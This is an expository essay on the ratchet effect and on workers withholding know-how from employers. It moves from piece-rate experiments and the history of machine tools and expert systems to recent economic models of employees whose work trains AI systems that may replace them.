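The ratchet effect can arise even when the worker starts with no private information. Bhaskar (2013), in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, considers a firm that installs new equipment when neither side knows how hard it will be to use. If the worker secretly reduces her effort, the firm may blame the equipment for the low output and offer easier terms, while she knows the equipment is better than it looks. She can quit if the new terms are too harsh, so she has nothing to lose by trying. The firm could discourage this by paying more for output now, but then she would gain by overworking for a while, collecting the extra pay, and quitting if the next terms were too demanding. In Bhaskar's model, the firm can't get any level of effort between the minimum and the maximum unless it leaves her some rent.

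### When competition for workers helps

An employer that cuts a good worker's rate may lose her to a competitor. Kanemoto and Macleod (1992), in *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Secondhand Workers*, showed that competition for experienced workers can make efficient piece rates possible again. Yet Carmichael and Macleod (2000), in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, concluded that in a competitive environment firms will inevitably cut rates, and workers will restrict output and keep good new ideas to themselves. Macleod co-wrote both papers, so they probably don't flatly contradict each other.

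They are about different secrets. Bhaskar, reviewing this literature, writes that the ratchet effect doesn't apply if the worker hides her own ability, but does if she hides something about the job. Suppose the worker in the example makes fourteen pieces because she has quick hands. If her employer cuts the rate, she can move to another shop that pays $1, so the employer has to match that or lose her. The other shop doesn't need to know she is fast, since a piece rate will pay her for her speed anyway. That fits an earlier working paper, Kanemoto and Macleod (1987), *The Ratchet Effect, the Market for Senior Workers, and Intertemporal Commitment*, in which the market for senior workers removes the ratchet effect even though other firms never learn what the first one found out.

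Now suppose she makes fourteen because she has discovered a better way to clamp the part. Once the employer has seen the method, it can teach everyone in the shop to use it. She can't threaten to take the method away, and other workers will use it for the going wage. Competition makes her position worse here, because a firm that has to match its rivals' costs can hardly keep paying extra for an idea it already has. Carmichael and Macleod find exceptions where competition is weaker, and they cite nineteenth-century English cotton spinning and the Lincoln Electric Company as an industry and a firm that did get workers to cooperate.

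An insurance adjuster has both kinds of secret. Her eye for a suspicious water stain would be useful to any insurer, but her knowledge of which leaks her own employer quietly pays for is worth little elsewhere. Before AI, we would have expected her to hide the second more than the first, and she might even have shown off her eye for stains. Laffont and Tirole contrast their firm, which tries to look inefficient, with the agent in a model by Bengt Holmström. That agent's future pay depends on how a competitive market rates his past performance, so he tries to look as able as possible.

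### Tests in the laboratory

Economists can rarely observe the ratchet effect directly in workplaces, because they don't know how much a worker could have produced. In an experiment, they can assign people an ability or measure it. The first experiments gave mixed results. Chaudhuri (1998) had one player set quotas and another choose output, and most producers revealed their ability at once. But the players who set the quotas seldom raised them for able producers, so producers had little reason to hide their ability. Cooper and colleagues (1999) ran a planning game with students and managers of Chinese firms, and found that participants playing high-productivity firms often held down their first-period output to avoid a harder target.

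In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) tested whether competition affects how often workers hide their ability. Workers of high or low ability chose high or low output, and firms could then in effect charge them a high or low fee for the second period. Without competition, many high-ability workers chose low output at first to avoid the higher fee. Competition nearly eliminated this, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. Workers in the experiment were hiding their own ability, which they could take to another firm. The result therefore supports Kanemoto and Macleod, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a worker hides a better method.

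In these games people picked a level of output from a menu. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, had participants do real work. At Texas Tech University, participants sat in separate booths and stuffed fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods, at 20 cents each. A first group of 42 people had a fixed rate throughout, and their output was a measure of what people could do with no reason to hold back. For 45 others, the rate would drop to 10 cents in the second period if they finished more than 29 envelopes in the first. Someone able to finish 34 envelopes in the first period and 44 in the second would earn $11.20 by working at full speed in both, and $14.60 by stopping at 29 in the first.

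Cardella and Depew also tried two versions in which the cut depended on a group of seven. If four or more of them went above 29, all seven lost half their rate. In one version the group worked without talking, and in the other they had three minutes alone together beforehand.

| First-period result | Average output | Made 29 or fewer | Stopped at 28 or 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
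| Cut depends on own output | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
| Cut depends on the group, no talking | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| Cut depends on the group, after talking | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

About a quarter of people wouldn't have passed 29 anyway, so roughly three fifths of those who could have passed it held back when the cut depended on their own output. In the silent groups hardly anybody held back, because each person could hope that others would. Three minutes of conversation restored much of the holding back, although nobody could check afterwards who had kept to an agreement. The evidence for this last effect is weaker because the fall in average output was only marginally significant, but the bunching just below the threshold is hard to explain in any other way.

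The simple example leaves out the benefit of practice, which workers can lose by holding back. People on the fixed rate got much faster with practice, going from 34.6 envelopes in the first period to 44.7 in the second. Cardella and Depew found that those who restricted their output were less productive later, probably because they had practised less.

### Whether workers notice the incentive

Participants in Cardella and Depew's experiment knew the threshold and the cut from the instructions. Real employers don't usually announce that they will punish good work, so workers have to anticipate it.

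Bellemare and Shearer (2015) ran a field experiment at a tree-planting firm in which planters could get a higher piece rate in future if their productivity in a trial period was low enough. The planters produced less during the trial than in a comparison period, apparently to hide their ability. Controlled tests like this on people doing their usual job are rare. Studies that look for the ratchet effect in companies' ordinary records are harder to interpret because, as Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) show in *The Ratchet Effect*, tests common in that literature can detect an effect where there is none.

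By contrast, much larger field experiments in a warehouse found little slowdown. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, worked with a firm whose employees picked customer orders and earned a bonus that depended on their speed relative to a target rate. The firm randomly assigned 1,294 new hires either to a scheme in which fast work would lead to tougher targets later or to one without that drawback. Abeler and colleagues estimated that fully rational workers would slow down by at least 5.5 percent, but the actual slowdown was 0.1 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a second experiment with 1,447 workers, which lasted ten months and gave them more chance to learn from one another, output fell by 1.0 percent.

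These workers did care about money, since their effort had risen by 12.5 percent when the firm earlier moved from plain hourly wages to bonuses with fixed targets. They might still have worked fast because they feared dismissal, so Abeler and colleagues also gave warehouse workers an online task where that fear couldn't matter. Under the warehouse's bonus scheme, 19 percent mentioned the effect on later pay when asked to describe the best strategy. Under a simpler scheme with the same kind of drawback, 44 percent did, and people slowed down about as much as the rational model predicted. Those who noticed the drawback online had also slowed down more in the warehouse.

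Three features of the original scheme helped hide the incentive. The scheme expressed it as a change in target rates rather than in dollars. Working fast today affected how much each unit of effort would earn later, which is hard to reason about. The targets also varied for other reasons. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, were more likely to notice the incentive.

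So the third premise of the argument for holding back, that the worker realises how sharing will hurt her, can be false for most of a workforce even after months of experience. Roy's operators knew how working fast would hurt them because their workmates had warned them.

An employee whose corrections train an AI system usually gets no such warning, and she can't see how a correction she makes today might affect her pay in two years. But the idea that the machine may take her job is much simpler than the idea of a moving target rate.

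### Cutters who misled their employers about a better tool

Most of these studies concern how fast people work. An experiment in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes 30 million soccer balls a year, comes closer to testing whether workers hide know-how. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues designed a new metal die for cutting a ball's five-sided panels out of artificial leather. It cut about 272 panels from a sheet, compared with about 250 for the usual die. That lowered the total cost of a ball by roughly 1 percent, in an industry with profit margins of around 8 percent.

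In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. When the researchers asked the others why, the most common answer was resistance from employees. More than 90 percent of firms paid their cutters a pure piece rate, and the new die slowed the cutters down, at least while they were learning to use it. Cutters would therefore lose pay while the owner saved leather. Some cutters distorted the information they gave their employers, saying that the die didn't work well.

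Atkin and colleagues then divided the 31 firms still in business into two groups. They reminded owners in one group about the die and offered another demonstration. In the other group they did the same, but also explained the cutters' incentives to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer per firm about a month's earnings each if they could show the owner they could use the die. Each group had 13 firms that hadn't yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 firms with the bonus offer had adopted it, and none of the other 13 had.

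The numbers are small, and the explanation given to the owners may account for part of the effect. Still, a one-off payment of $150 to a cutter and $120 to a printer seems to have changed what owners heard about a tool that would save the median firm about $413 every month. Cutters' wages were less than 1 percent of the cost of a ball, so owners could easily have paid for the lost time. Either they hadn't thought of it or they thought changing how they paid people was too much trouble.

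This wasn't quite a ratchet, because the cutters worried that the rate would stay the same while the work got slower. The die didn't threaten their jobs and, if anything, slightly increased the demand for cutters. They misled their employers to avoid a temporary loss of pay.

### Where AI training is different

After a rate cut the employer still needs the worker, which limits how far it can push her. In the piece-rate example, it has to leave her $3 a week or she will quit. An employer with a trained AI system may not need her at any piece rate. She would be no worse off if she could move straight to her next best job and clear the same $3, but she has to find that job first, and its pay may have fallen too. A rate cut aimed at her would have cost her slower colleague nothing, but a system that can do the job replaces them both.

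The system also keeps what it has learned. Competition protected the worker with quick hands because she took her skill with her when she left. If her employer has trained a system on her work, she still takes her skill, but a copy stays behind. The employer can then use her ability without her and give it to everyone else, much like the better clamp. Kanemoto and Macleod's reassuring result may therefore stop applying to the workers whom competition used to protect, and the adjuster now has a reason to hide her eye for stains as well as her employer's unwritten exceptions.

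Disclosing knowledge is also harder to undo than working fast. A machinist who has one fast week can slow down again and hope her boss thinks it was luck, but an adjuster who has written down the rule for hidden leaks can't take it back.

Most people who train AI systems at work also aren't on piece rates, which are now rare in rich countries, according to IZA World of Labor's *The rise and fall of piecework*. The worker in the example gives up $2 a week by holding back, so it's worthwhile only if she thinks a rate cut is fairly likely. A salaried adjuster who writes a thin page about leaks gives up no pay that week, so a much smaller fear could be enough to make her hold back, unless her employer pays for good explanations or notices bad ones.

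The adjuster has even less reason to hold back if her colleagues know the same rule. In Cardella and Depew's silent groups, people mostly didn't hold back when the outcome depended on others, even though a group could keep its rate with three members working flat out. An unwritten rule is harder to protect, because one clear explanation from anyone may be enough to teach it to the system. Suppose eleven colleagues know the exception, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet. The chance that all eleven do, so that her own silence makes a difference, is 31 percent. If each has a 70 percent chance, it falls to 2 percent.

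## What stopped experts' knowledge from reaching earlier machines

An expert who leaves something out may be withholding it or unable to put it into words. Engineers have been trying to copy skilled workers' knowledge into machines since the 1940s, and the machines often ended up with only part of it. Fear of replacement may be one reason, but some of the gaps arose where nobody had a job to protect, and others because managers or engineers never asked.

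### Recording a machinist's hands

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal into parts. In the 1940s a machinist steered it with cranks and levers and judged the cut by eye, ear and touch. In 1946 and 1947 Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, built a system they called record-playback, which could repeat those movements. Someone made the first part by hand, or traced a template with a stylus, while the system recorded the motion along each axis on magnetic tape. When the tape was played back, motors repeated the recorded motion to about a thousandth of an inch, and the machine cut more parts. The historian David Noble told the system's story in the essay *Social choice in machine design* (1979) and at greater length in *Forces of Production* (1984).

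Record-playback didn't require machinists to explain their work. Peaslee pointed out that the tape would pick up adjustments a machinist made without thinking, such as small corrections for a worn tool. An engineer could also cut out the pauses and re-record over a mistake. But the tape held only what the machinist had done to one piece of metal. If the next piece was harder or the cutter was duller, the machine still repeated the same motions.

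Machinists had no opportunity to hold back knowledge from this system, because the engineers did the machining for the recordings themselves. Holmes later recalled that the engineers didn't tell the union about the project. Relations with the union were bad, since a strike in early 1946 had shut all of General Electric's plants and won the workers a raise. So we can't learn from the trial how machinists would have behaved if the company had asked them to make the tapes.

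### Why managers preferred numerical control

General Electric soon shelved record-playback in favour of numerical control, in which a programmer in an office works from the blueprint and writes the path of the cutting tool as a long list of numerical instructions that drive the machine. John Parsons, a manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, convinced the US Air Force of the idea's value in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the first such machine in 1952. Noble puts military spending on the technology at $62 million or more by 1959. The Air Force also paid for over a hundred machines in its suppliers' factories.

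Noble argues that managers liked numerical control because it moved decisions from the machinist to the office. With record-playback, a machinist had to make the tape for each new part, and in doing so set the speeds and the number of cuts. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at General Electric, told Noble that numerical control put the machine in management's hands, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Managers had some reason to worry about workers controlling output. Bethlehem Steel had complained to General Electric that the men who ground its steel rolls were deciding how many to finish, perhaps eight a day no matter what. Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, found in 1968 that machinists had kept control of the work, and their old pay scale, only where firms used record-playback or other manual programming methods.

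If Noble is right, the possibility that workers would hold back influenced the technology before any machinist had withheld anything from a tape. Managers expected to depend on machinists who might limit what they recorded, so they chose a method that seemed likely to work without them.

There are good objections to this account. Record-playback had technical faults, some of which Noble himself describes. It copied any error in the template, its motors added error during both recording and replay, and its roughly 200 electronic tubes looked too complicated for a shop floor. It also couldn't cut anything that a machinist couldn't. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, note that the first numerically controlled tools made helicopter parts that demanded more precision than even skilled operators could easily achieve.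 They link the later spread of the technology to cheaper, less precise Japanese machines designed for ordinary manufacturers. Noble answers the point about precision by arguing that machinists could already do more than 90 percent of metalworking jobs.

Historians were divided too. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, reports that most academic reviews of the book were positive, but that the labour historian David Brody called its approach dogmatic and Merritt Roe Smith criticised it for neglecting economic explanations. MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, drew on Noble's research but warned against treating control as something firms want for its own sake. Supervision costs money, so a firm seeking profit will pay for control only where it increases profit.

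In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a machine-tool software company, wrote that small workshops had adopted numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. He added that an experienced machinist usually still ran the machine. The journalist James Fallows replied that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of the machines, though he also found parts of Noble's argument overstated.

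Noble's best evidence about motives comes from engineers recalling a decision about thirty years later, and they also cite accuracy, cost and weak marketing as reasons. Control clearly mattered to some of the people involved, but it's much harder to show that record-playback would have succeeded if managers hadn't cared about control.

Few of the MIT engineers had ever machined anything, and Noble writes that they assumed they could easily reproduce a machinist's skill but soon found they couldn't. Programming became the main obstacle to making the machines profitable. On the shop floor, cutters wore down and castings sprang back when unclamped, so firms still needed experienced people to prevent scrap and collisions. In *Automation and skill*, Adler (1987) reviewed research from several countries and concluded that automation generally works best when it adds to workers' skills.

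### Turning an expert into rules

Expert systems, which companies began buying in the early 1980s, dealt with reasoning, so this time experts had to explain how they thought. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and applies the rules to new cases. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections, had several hundred rules. Under one of them, roughly, a bacterium that is rod-shaped, does not hold a particular stain and grows without oxygen is probably *Bacteroides*, with a strength of 0.6. When two rules with strengths *a* and *b* supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. The physicians therefore had to supply sensible strengths as well as sensible rules.

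The person who got this knowledge from the expert and put it into a usable form was the knowledge engineer, a role that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum (1977) described in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*. Drawing knowledge out of an expert is called elicitation, and knowledge engineers had three main ways of doing it:

- In an interview, the engineer asks the expert how she does the job. This is quick, but she may describe the way she learned to do it and leave out what she does now.
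- In a think-aloud protocol, she works on a case while saying whatever passes through her mind. The engineer hears what she is paying attention to and misses what she does without attention.
- In a case review, they go back over past decisions and ask what would have changed them. This uncovers exceptions, but only those that appear in the cases they choose.

Feigenbaum used the term "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" to mean that the slow work of getting knowledge out of people limited expert systems more than computing did. *Learning Linear Causal Models*, a textbook chapter, adds that for some tasks there is no human expert to interview. Feigenbaum's term doesn't distinguish between the possible reasons the work was slow. An expert might be unable or unwilling to explain what she knows, or an engineer might ask the wrong questions.

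### A rule that fails on its author's own case

Suppose a knowledge engineer in 1985 asks the insurance adjuster how she tells a gradual leak from a sudden one. She says she looks at the stain. Plaster leaves a ring each time it gets wet and dries out, so several rings mean that the leak has gone on for a long time. The engineer writes:

*If the stain has three or more rings, then the leak is gradual.*

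He tries the rule on forty of her old claims, and it disagrees with her on one. The stain in the photograph has four rings, yet she treated the leak as sudden and the insurer paid. When he asks why, she says that anyone can see it was sudden. So he puts the picture next to a four-ring stain that she judged gradual and asks what is different. After a minute she points to the skirting board, which is swollen in one picture and straight in the other. In the house with the straight board, a washing-machine hose had split, and the family had used the machine four times that week before they noticed. The engineer changes the rule:

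*If the stain has three or more rings and the wood near it is swollen, then the leak is gradual.*

This rule will also fail the first time someone applies it to a tiled room with no wood. The adjuster will probably decide that case correctly too, and will then have to work out how they did it.

MYCIN's builders had similar difficulties. According to *Advanced Information Systems*, a survey of the field, MYCIN worked well when its rules were complete and correct, but the rules were hard to set up, and it was hard to find which rule had caused a mistake. The researchers added a second program, TEIRESIAS, which explained how MYCIN had reached a conclusion and helped a physician change the rules if the conclusion was wrong.

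An adjuster who wanted to protect her job could leave the engineer with the same notes. She would offer the rule about rings, keep quiet about the wood, and pretend to notice it only when he put both photographs in front of her.

### What people can't explain when they have nothing to hide

Psychologists have found the same gap between doing and telling in laboratories, where the participants had no jobs at risk. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to run a simulated sugar factory. In each round they chose the size of the workforce and tried to keep production at a target. In simplified units, the factory followed this rule:

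output now = 2 × workforce − previous output + a small random error

With practice, people got better at hitting the target but not at answering questions about how the factory behaved. Explaining the task to them beforehand improved their answers but not their control of the factory. So people can learn to do a task and learn to explain it separately.

But skills that experts cannot explain can often be explained later. A well-known example is sorting newly hatched chicks by sex, which takes years to learn. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) worked with a veteran chick sexer and identified a small structure whose shape usually gives the answer. They showed novices photographs of chicks before and after a short written explanation, and accuracy rose from about 60 percent to 84 percent. The novices hadn't acquired the whole skill, since photographs are easier than live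 chicks, which professionals sort at about a thousand an hour. Still, once somebody asked about the right feature, much of what had looked impossible to explain fitted on a sheet of paper.

### What the engineers left out

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years doing fieldwork among people who built expert systems. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), she reported that the builders left out large parts of their own work when they described it. They counted designing and programming as their real work and tended to omit things like meetings and talking to colleagues. Forsythe thought they were similarly selective about experts' work. She linked this to what the builders called falling off the "knowledge cliff", when a system that handles familiar cases well fails badly on one slightly outside its range. They considered this a technical problem, but she argued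 that their unspoken assumptions contributed to it.

On this account, some knowledge never reached the machine because nobody asked for it. An engineer who thinks of knowledge as a set of rules in one person's head won't find out that, on one claim in ten, the adjuster phones a plumber she trusts. She could easily mention this and isn't hiding it.

In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for an MIT course, Daniel Roy disputed Forsythe's emphasis. He argued that the engineers' narrow idea of knowledge came largely from the restrictive forms in which a program had to store it. Engineers could have corrected mistaken assumptions by watching experts at work, but if the format was the problem, they would still have had no way to store what they saw in the program.

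Wall Street had expected the expert-system market to reach $4 billion, but it reached only about a tenth of that. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced early commercial systems and found that only about a third were still in active use and maintained in 1992. The most important reasons for abandonment were that users didn't accept the systems, the developers left, nobody managed the change from building to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed. Most of the abandoned systems had not failed technically or economically.

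This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that secretive experts ruined early expert systems. Gill looked at systems that companies had managed to build, so the study may have missed projects that collapsed because an expert wouldn't cooperate. Some users may also have rejected a system because it threatened their jobs. But those users often weren't the experts whose knowledge was in it, and refusing to use a finished system is different from hiding knowledge while someone builds it.

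Companies also tended to choose problems that didn't require drawing much knowledge out of experts. In a 1980s survey of British businesses, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the systems in use were relatively simple in form and scope. In the United States, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik wrote in *Expert Systems* (1986) that the programming style behind many early systems suited tasks that required a small body of knowledge that seldom changed. Experts doing such tasks had less knowledge to withhold and probably less trouble explaining it.

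### Experts with little to lose

In the mid-1980s Aldo Cimino, the Campbell Soup Company's authority on repairing the huge cookers that sterilise canned soup, was close to retirement after more than forty years there. Engineers from Texas Instruments interviewed him and turned his answers into about 150 rules that plant staff could use to diagnose faults. Because he was about to leave, teaching the machine would cost him little or no future pay. His cooperation is consistent with the argument that experts hold back knowledge to protect their pay, but pride in his work could also explain it. Companies often built expert systems because a specialist was leaving, so the best-known successes probably include an unusual number of experts with little or no future pay to lose.

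Early systems could fall short even when the expert was willing to share what he knew. Jack Myers, a former chairman of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh, co-created a program called INTERNIST-1 and spent years putting his own diagnostic knowledge into it. By 1982 it covered about 500 diseases and had taken some fifteen person-years of work. In *INTERNIST-1*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the program on 19 difficult published cases containing 43 diagnoses. It got 25 right, while the patients' own hospital doctors got 28 and the specialists who discussed the cases for publication got 35. The causes the researchers listed included the program's inability to reason about anatomy or about how an illness develops over time.

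MYCIN did better on a narrower task. Outside specialists judged its advice on ten meningitis cases and found 65 percent of it acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for members of Stanford's medical faculty. For some problems, then, a willing expert can tell an engineer enough to build a system that performs well.

The evidence that experts misled knowledge engineers to save their jobs is thin, partly because neither Forsythe nor Gill set out to measure it. A better-documented case of withholding comes from physicists, who were concerned about rival laboratories rather than machines. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed British scientists who were trying to build a new type of laser. None of them succeeded from published papers alone, and they needed contact with someone who had already built one. Some of those people were competitors and answered questions without volunteering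 anything. One told Collins that he had always told the truth, but not the whole truth. Others were happy to help but didn't know which details of their own apparatus made it work.

### How to separate the two causes

An employer could find out by changing the expert's incentives and the method of elicitation separately. Suppose it divides a large group of adjusters at random into four. Two groups get a credible guarantee of their jobs and pay, whatever the new system can do. One group with the guarantee and one without it answer questions in an ordinary interview, and the other two compare pairs of contrasting cases, as the engineer did with the photographs. The employer then tests each adjuster's rules on 100 claims she has never discussed and counts how often they match her own decision. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

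| Average matches out of 100 | No guarantee | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | 70 | 78 |
| Contrasting cases | 88 | 90 |

In the interviews, the guarantee adds eight matches. The questions were the same, so the adjusters without it were probably holding something back. Among adjusters with the guarantee, the contrasting cases add twelve matches, which suggests that these people were willing to explain more than they could unaided. Without the guarantee, the same method adds eighteen. Better elicitation therefore helps people put their knowledge into words and also makes it harder for them to withhold it. An employer that tried only the better method would see matches rise from 70 to 88 and might wrongly attribute the whole gain to tacit knowledge. The ten mismatches that remain with both the guarantee and the contrasting cases could be skill that no one has yet managed to put into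 words, or they could come from adjusters who don't believe the guarantee.

Paying for good answers is a less precise test. If the employer offers $20 for every match, an adjuster who was saving effort and one who was protecting her job both have a reason to say more, so an improvement doesn't show which motive had held her back. It does suggest that she could have said more all along. The soccer-ball cutters in Sialkot, for example, needed no help putting their knowledge into words when they stood to earn a month's pay for demonstrating the new die.

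A guarantee might also make people work harder out of relief or gratitude. To check, the employer could ask the same adjusters to also explain a part of their job that the system will never do, such as training new colleagues. If fear was the reason for the thin answers, the guarantee should improve their explanations of how they decide claims but make little difference to those about training.

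## Economic models of workers who train their replacement

If an insurer could guarantee a claims adjuster's job and pay regardless of what its AI system learned from her, she would lose her main reason to hold back knowledge. Few employers make such promises, and their staff might not believe them. Since 2025, economists have modelled what workers and firms do without such a guarantee. In their models, a worker can gain by limiting what the system learns. The models differ on whether training the system raises or lowers her pay, and on how much the firm loses if she holds back knowledge.

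### Bargaining with a firm that already has the system

The model of Cullen and colleagues has two periods. In each, the firm and each worker bargain over her wage, and then she decides how much of her knowledge to contribute. Her output equals her contribution, up to a maximum *θ* set by her skill. Between the periods, the firm trains an AI system on what the workers contributed. In the second period, that system can produce *α* in any position the firm leaves empty.

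The firm and an experienced worker then have only the difference between *θ* and *α* to divide. If her bargaining strength gives her a share *γ* of it,

second-period wage = *γ* × (*θ* − *α*)

The wage is zero if the system is at least as good as she is. In the first period she weighs this future loss against the trouble of hiding what she knows, such as having to avoid monitored channels. Her current wage doesn't affect the choice because she has already agreed to it, and the firm can't make it depend on knowledge it can't observe.

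Suppose an insurer has several equally skilled adjusters, each able to produce $100,000 in a period, and evenly splits the gains from employing them. The AI system can reach 60 percent of the best adjuster's first-period output. An adjuster who withholds half her knowledge produces $50,000 and puts in $4,000 worth of effort hiding what she withholds.

| Per adjuster, in thousands of dollars | No AI | AI, adjusters unaware | AI, adjusters aware and withholding |
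|---|---|---|---|
| First-period output | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| What the system can produce alone | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| First-period wage | 50 | 50 | 27 |
| Second-period wage | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Adjuster's total, less the cost of hiding | 100 | 70 | 58 |
| Insurer's total | 100 | 130 | 88 |

Without AI, nothing an adjuster reveals can affect her later pay, so she contributes everything she knows. Unaware adjusters also contribute everything, and their second-period wage falls to $20,000. In this example the system moves $30,000 from each of them to the insurer but adds nothing to output, because the adjusters are still better at the job. Output would rise if the system could outperform some of the adjusters.

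Now suppose the adjusters know what the system is for, and each expects the others to withhold knowledge. If one adjuster contributes everything, the system's output rises from $30,000 to $60,000 and her later wage falls from $35,000 to $20,000. She would lose $15,000 to save $4,000, so she withholds too.

### How withholding can hurt the firm and the workers

The aware adjusters end up with less than the unaware ones. Withholding knowledge was sensible for each of them given her wage, but the insurer expected it and so agreed to a lower wage at the start. The insurer also does worse than it would without AI. It loses $27,000 per adjuster in the first period, when output halves, and gains only $15,000 in the second, when wages are lower. Both sides would be better off if the insurer could convince the adjusters that it would never train a system on their work.

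Cullen and colleagues prove that an extreme version of this must happen if workers can hide everything at no cost, each worker's knowledge improves the system whatever the others contribute, and the system never outperforms any worker. Nobody then contributes anything in the first period, so the firm produces nothing and the system learns nothing. The second period is the same as it would have been without AI, and everyone has lost the first period's income. A real employer would notice if its workforce produced nothing for a year, so the theorem shows that such losses are possible but gives little indication of their likely size.

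The adjusters in the example could also all choose to share. If all the others contribute everything, the system will reach $60,000 whatever one adjuster does, so she saves herself the $4,000 and contributes everything too. The totals are then the same as for unaware adjusters. More generally, in the model, the more a worker's colleagues share, the less her own knowledge adds to the system, so she has less reason to withhold it. Telling workers how the firm will use their data may therefore change little if each expects the others to share.

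The firm's loss depends on the questionable assumption that a worker who hides knowledge also produces less. Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, point out that talking off the record and writing less detailed documents need not reduce output, and that workers in Cullen and colleagues' survey choose these methods most often. Suppose the adjusters still produce $100,000 each but let the system learn from only half of what they know. Each adjuster's total is then $83,000, and the insurer's is $113,000 per adjuster, which is $17,000 less than with unaware adjusters but more than without AI.

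So the conclusion that a firm might be better off giving up AI applies mainly where withholding knowledge harms current work. For example, a programmer who stops writing notes on her code slows down colleagues who have to use it, but an insurance adjuster who leaves an exception out of a written procedure can still apply it correctly to her own claims.

The model also assumes that workers can choose how much to reveal, but Cullen and colleagues' only evidence for this is workers' own beliefs. The model has only two periods, so workers have no reason to hide anything in the second. If the system kept learning, workers would have a reason to hold back for as long as they expected to bargain again.

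### When good work ends the job

Gans and Landry build on a 1984 model by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, which explains why firms might pay more than they need to pay to fill a job. A firm can't watch its workers all the time, but if it pays well enough that losing the job would hurt, they will work even when nobody is watching.

In Gans and Landry's version, the firm no longer needs the worker once the AI system has learned her job. She has three choices. She can shirk, which takes no effort and produces nothing. She can cooperate, working in a way that the system can learn from. Or she can obstruct, producing as much as if she cooperated while the system learns nothing.

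Let *c* be the yearly cost of her effort, *s* the rate at which the firm detects shirking, and *t* the rate at which her cooperation completes the training. If *t* is 0.25 a year, the training takes four years on average. Her rent, *V*, is here the total over all the years she can expect to keep the job.

Without AI, shirking saves her *c* a year but exposes her to losing *V* at rate *s*. She works if *sV* is at least *c*, so the job has to be worth at least *c*/*s* to her. With AI, she can also lose the job by working, because good work completes the training at rate *t*. Shirking now adds only *s* − *t* to her risk of losing it. To keep her working, the firm has to raise her rent to

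*V* = *c*/(*s* − *t*)

The wage that provides this rent, with an interest rate of *r*, is

*w* = *c* + (*r* + *t*)*V*

Suppose a worker produces $100,000 a year, her effort costs her the equivalent of $40,000, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The firm takes two years on average to detect shirking (*s* = 0.5), and training the AI takes four years (*t* = 0.25). Without AI, her rent is $80,000 and her wage is $44,000. When her work trains the AI, her rent has to rise to $160,000 and her wage to $88,000.

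Some of that raise only makes up for the shorter job. A wage of $64,000 would keep her rent at $80,000 if she worked properly until the system replaced her. But at that wage she would be better off shirking, because the effort she saved would be worth more to her than keeping the job for four years on average instead of two. The other $24,000 of the raise is needed to keep her from shirking. She therefore gains from AI overall, even though she is training the system that will take her job.

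In this model, raising a worker's pay doesn't stop her from obstructing the AI's training. Cooperating and obstructing take the same effort and earn the same wage, so she chooses whichever lets her keep the job longer. If training would take four years on average and the firm would need five to catch her obstructing, she obstructs. A higher wage makes losing the job worse in either case, so it doesn't change her choice. To get her to cooperate, the firm has to detect obstruction faster or train the system more slowly.

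### Why a firm might slow its own training

Even a firm that could detect obstruction immediately might not train its system as fast as possible. Suppose the finished system will do the worker's $100,000 of work every year at no cost, which makes it worth $2 million at 5 percent interest. The table shows the firm's total earnings, in today's money, at different training speeds.

| Average time to train | Worker's rent | Yearly wage | Value to the firm |
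|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $80,000 | $44,000 | $1.120 million |
| 10 years | $100,000 | $55,000 | $1.633 million |
| 4.4 years | $145,000 | $80,000 | $1.709 million |
| 4 years | $160,000 | $88,000 | $1.707 million |
| 3.3 years | $200,000 | $110,000 | $1.686 million |
| 2.5 years | $400,000 | $220,000 | $1.511 million |

A firm that could finish training the system in two and a half years would choose to take about four and a half. Faster training always increases the combined payoff of the firm and the worker, but beyond that pace the worker's rent grows by more than the total does, so the firm is left with less. The worker never obstructs or shirks in this solution, because the firm pays her enough and slows the training enough to prevent it. An observer would therefore see no bad behaviour, even though the threat of it delayed the system.

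At 3.3 years, the firm pays her more than she produces, because she is also building an asset for it. Gans and Landry note that a system that learns slowly can therefore create a job that would not otherwise exist. For example, a worker who produces $42,000 isn't worth hiring at a wage of $44,000, but she may be worth hiring at $55,000 if a system learns from her as she works.

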